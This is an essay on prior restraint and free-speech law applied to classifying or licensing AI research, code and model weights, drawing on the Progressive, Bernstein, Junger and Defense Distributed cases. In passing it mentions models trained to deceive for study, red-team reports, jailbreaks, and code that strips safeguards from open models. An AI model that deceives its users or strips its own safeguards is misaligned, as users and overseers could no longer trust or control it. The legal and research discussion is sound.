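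In March 1979 the government learned that The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret". The magazine said that the information was already public and that citizens needed it to debate nuclear policy. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the article's technical parts.

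Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But it contained concepts he considered vital and could not find in public sources. He thought they might help a medium-sized country "move faster in developing a hydrogen weapon" by helping it avoid blind alleys. As an example, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who did not fully account for the fact that neutrons from one fission can cause others. No nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year.

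Warren reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were different because they were history and the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment. In this case, the Atomic Energy Act also prohibited the disclosure. He thought that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage free speech, but a later court could correct that mistake, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

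The magazine later asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the order, arguing that the bomb's three key concepts were already public. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers then printed the secret information, the government gave up, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning, which does not bind other judges. The case is still the closest precedent for stopping the publication of a technical article.

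### Encryption code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and later in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export any of them. After he sued, it conceded in 1995 that its rules did not restrict the paper, but still insisted on a licence for the code and instructions.

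A federal district judge ruled in 1996 that the ITAR licensing rules for encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton then moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. The same judge struck down Commerce's version of the rules in August 1997, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

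Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) agreed with her. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority replied that programmers write source code for people to read, that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations, and that its practical function did not remove its First Amendment protection.

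The licensing rules also failed the *Freedman* conditions. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline once they referred an application to the president, and no court could review the decision. Limiting the rules to exports did not make them lawful, because cutting a speaker off from foreign listeners still restricts the speaker.

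Commerce had denied encryption software the exclusions for published information and fundamental research, so the rules applied to Bernstein even though he meant to publish. For most other research, those exclusions keep the EAR from requiring a license to publish, which protects BIS from the same constitutional challenge.

The Ninth Circuit soon withdrew the opinion by its order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Judges can still find the opinion persuasive, but no court has to follow it, even in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers.

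The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more formal weight. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that musicians can read but most people cannot.

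The court also held that a judge may consider what code does when deciding whether the government can regulate it. It said the test is intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important government interest without restricting more speech than necessary. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them. The court did not apply this test to the encryption rules. Commerce had just changed them, so the court sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether Junger could challenge the new version. The holding that source code is speech still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

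### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a company that designs guns for 3D printers, has brought the most recent cases. It first sued the State Department, which treated posting its design files as an export. In 2015 a federal judge in Texas refused to let the company post the files during the suit, and the two sides later settled.

New Jersey's attorney general then sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, and the state's legislature made it a crime to give computer code for printing guns to anyone but a licensed manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The company sued and lost in the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

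That court accepted that code can be speech but would not protect all of it. Colion Noir's *Third Circuit*, a gun-rights advocate's commentary, quotes the ruling that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" is not protected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the company lost because it had not presented enough facts to show that its files were expressive.

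In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. A Supreme Court ruling on that question would matter at least as much for AI as for guns.

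### Mark and Scher on classifying AI research

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply this body of law to licensing the release of AI models and to classifying AI research. They call both policies sound, so their doubts about classification are more persuasive.

They treat algorithms and weights separately. People write training algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects them. The claim to protection is strongest for academic work, and courts might protect a company's algorithms less. Weights are a vast set of numbers produced by a training run. Nobody discusses the numbers individually, and the weights instruct a machine rather than a person.

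Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. They say that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the *Bernstein* majority expressed no opinion on it because the case did not involve any. The comparison is still reasonable, and the Third Circuit's ruling on purely functional code now supports it better than *Bernstein* did.

Stamping a document "secret" does not by itself restrain the press, they argue. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the New York Times got them, and the restraint began only when the government asked a court to stop publication. If officials enforced an AI classification scheme by asking a court to block a researcher's paper, they would be imposing a classic prior restraint rather than running a licensing system with safeguards, and they would have to meet Stewart's test.

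Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence to lawfully stop the publication of an AI paper. In 1979 people knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but as of September 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. They found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

Mark and Scher argue that the government would also need a new statute. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) when it rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. After *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has authority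 to classify AI research in general, although they allow that emergency powers might apply in a true emergency.

BIS might answer that the Export Control Reform Act already lets it control technology and software. Commerce relied on that act in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and Legion LegalTech's lawsuit disputed Commerce's reading of it. Using the act to stop a paper would be harder to defend, because BIS has told researchers that its rules do not restrict their ability to publish, and judges give more weight to an agency's interpretation if it has been consistent.

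Mark and Scher also worry that federal rulemaking is too slow. An important rule can involve a White House review of up to 90 days, a month or two of public comment and a second review of up to 90 days. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from such steps. Export rules already skip most of the public comment, so a government in a hurry might be tempted to use them instead.

### Knowledge that is secret from birth

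Mark and Scher cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, as their precedent for classifying AI research. The act creates a category called Restricted Data. It includes all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy, except data the government has released from the category.

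If a physicist at a private university worked out a new way to trigger a hydrogen bomb, her notes would be Restricted Data from the moment she wrote them, without any official's decision. This would be true even if she had never held a government grant or seen a classified document. Such knowledge is often called "born secret". Under ordinary classification, information is open until an official decides to classify it, and the official can do so only if the government has some control over it.

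Physicists had practised this kind of secrecy before the law required it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers, including measurements indicating that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Mark and Scher cite a history of classification that suggests the German programme might have gone differently if its scientists had seen the American results.

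An AI version of the act would be much harder to write. Nuclear weapons are a narrow subject, and a reader who learns how to build one still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. A restriction on "all data concerning" the training of advanced AI would cover university lectures and much of the work on alignment. A researcher who discovered why a model deceives its users might commit a crime by telling the model's developer. Congress could restrict fewer subjects, but it would have to know in advance which were dangerous. Mark and Scher concede that the internet has already made research secrecy hard to enforce. They also concede that AI would make it harder, because people can share AI research and begin developing AI on personal computers.

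The existing act already matters to a few red teams. If a model pieced together a secret weapon design from public facts, its answer would probably be Restricted Data, and section 734.8 would not entitle the team to publish it.

### A paper and its code

A paper in prose has the strongest protection. Even in Bernstein's case, the State Department gave up its claim to control the paper. The government would need both a statute that allowed it and proof that met Stewart's test to stop a university team from publishing an interpretability result. People who have promised the government secrecy have weaker protection. In 1980, the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer.

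The training code that accompanies a paper is probably speech too, because readers use it to see exactly what the authors did, including details that affect the result and that prose often leaves out. The Sixth Circuit would protect the code outright. The Third Circuit would want evidence of an expressive use, which the authors could supply by showing that other researchers read and discuss the code.

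The government could still regulate what the code does. A rule against posting a program that removes the safeguards from any open model at the press of a button might survive intermediate scrutiny if officials could show that people used the program to cause harm. But a rule against all code for training from human feedback would restrict far more speech than necessary, since developers also use such code to make models safer.

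### Model weights

Several scholars think the government has broad power over model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 essay about a California safety bill, makes a fuller case, noting that no human writes a model's weights and that leading interpretability experts took months to begin understanding those of a medium-sized model.

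On this view, a rule that restricts weights because of what they enable does not restrict anyone's message. According to the essay, even a court that found some expression in the weights would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and preventing mass-casualty attacks is obviously an important interest. On the same account, a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government would still be unconstitutional, and so might a licensing system in which officials rejected every safety certificate unread.

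Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. In June 2026 the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called for lawyers to find test cases that would establish frontier AI as protected expression.

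The narrower view of free speech is more convincing for a commercial model that a developer releases for people to use than for a small model that a team has trained to deceive and released so that others can study how the deception works. The deceptive model's weights have an intended expressive use in the Third Circuit's sense. As interpretability improves, researchers will also be able to read more in weights, which will weaken the claim that nobody can understand them.

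Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because if Congress leaves the protections out and the courts later decide that weights are speech, they could strike down the whole system at once, perhaps when officials most need it.

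Under *Freedman* and *Bernstein*, a licensing law would need written standards for refusing a release, a firm deadline and quick access to a court. Current export law would do badly on court access, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review. A secret standard would also be hard to defend. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" federal licensing system for AI models whose framework the Trump administration had not published by mid-October, leaving it unclear which models were covered.

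Safeguards would not solve every problem. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### A private report for foreign colleagues

Suppose a red team writes a report on how a model helps with cyberattacks, decides not to publish it, and wants to send it to colleagues in London and Seoul. The report is speech, and *Bernstein* supports the team's right to address foreigners. But the government has a stronger case here than with a public paper, because it is regulating a transfer to particular people and the team remains free to discuss the subject in public.

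Courts have accepted some restrictions of this kind. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving certain training to foreign terrorist groups, even though the plaintiffs wanted to teach peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The government did not have to prove that the groups were planning an imminent attack. In 2008 a federal judge in Arizona upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although he had argued that code was speech.

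Neither case gives officials unlimited power over ordinary colleagues. The groups in *Holder* were on a published list of terrorist organisations. A licence requirement for technology on the control list, such as a method for producing ricin, would probably survive a court challenge. An "is informed" letter that barred a company from sending any jailbreak to any foreigner, without giving reasons or an end date, would look much more like the open-ended discretion that the *Bernstein* majority condemned.

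### Can faster AI progress meet the test?

The government might ask a judge to stop a company from publishing a training method that would lead to more powerful AI six months sooner. The harm from publication might be irreparable, because nobody can withdraw a method once others have learned it. But it would hardly be direct, because readers would have to adopt the method, find enough chips and train a model, and then somebody would have to misuse the model or lose control of it. It would not be immediate either, because all this takes time and the government could intervene at several points.

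The government's best reply is to cite *The Progressive*. Judge Warren blocked the article because it might help a country build a bomb sooner, though he did not find that any country could build one from the article or that it would cause a war. He let the size of the possible disaster make up for its uncertainty. Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone could make the same argument about a training method.

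The comparison with the hydrogen bomb article in *United States v. Progressive* fails for most AI papers. Judge Warren knew that the article concerned a specific weapon, which only five countries had. Faster AI progress produces both better medical software and better cyberattacks, and a judge cannot tell which will matter more. The government would also have to show that its order would delay others' access to the method. Many of the innovations Barnett studied took so little computing that another laboratory might publish the same method within months. On that evidence, the order could fail even the less strict test in *Junger*, because it might not reduce the harm.

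Better evidence could change this in a rare case. Epoch AI's agents found only a small part of a published method's improvement on their own, and similar experiments might show how many failed approaches a particular paper would save its readers from trying. If officials could prove that one unpublished result was the last thing needed to build a system that lets amateurs design pandemic viruses, and that no rival was close to finding it, they would have a case much like Warren's, although they would still need a statute.

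More specific dangers are more likely to meet the test. If a paper contained a working attack on software that hospitals still used, publication could harm patients within hours. A judge might reasonably order the authors to wait a few days for the supplier's fix. Complete, tested instructions for making a nerve agent would be a strong candidate for a longer order, though the government would have to explain why someone was likely to use them soon.

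To be effective, any order would have to come before the authors posted the paper. The government abandoned its case against The Progressive after newspapers printed the secret, and people in several countries can download thousands of copies of a preprint before a lawyer has time to review it.
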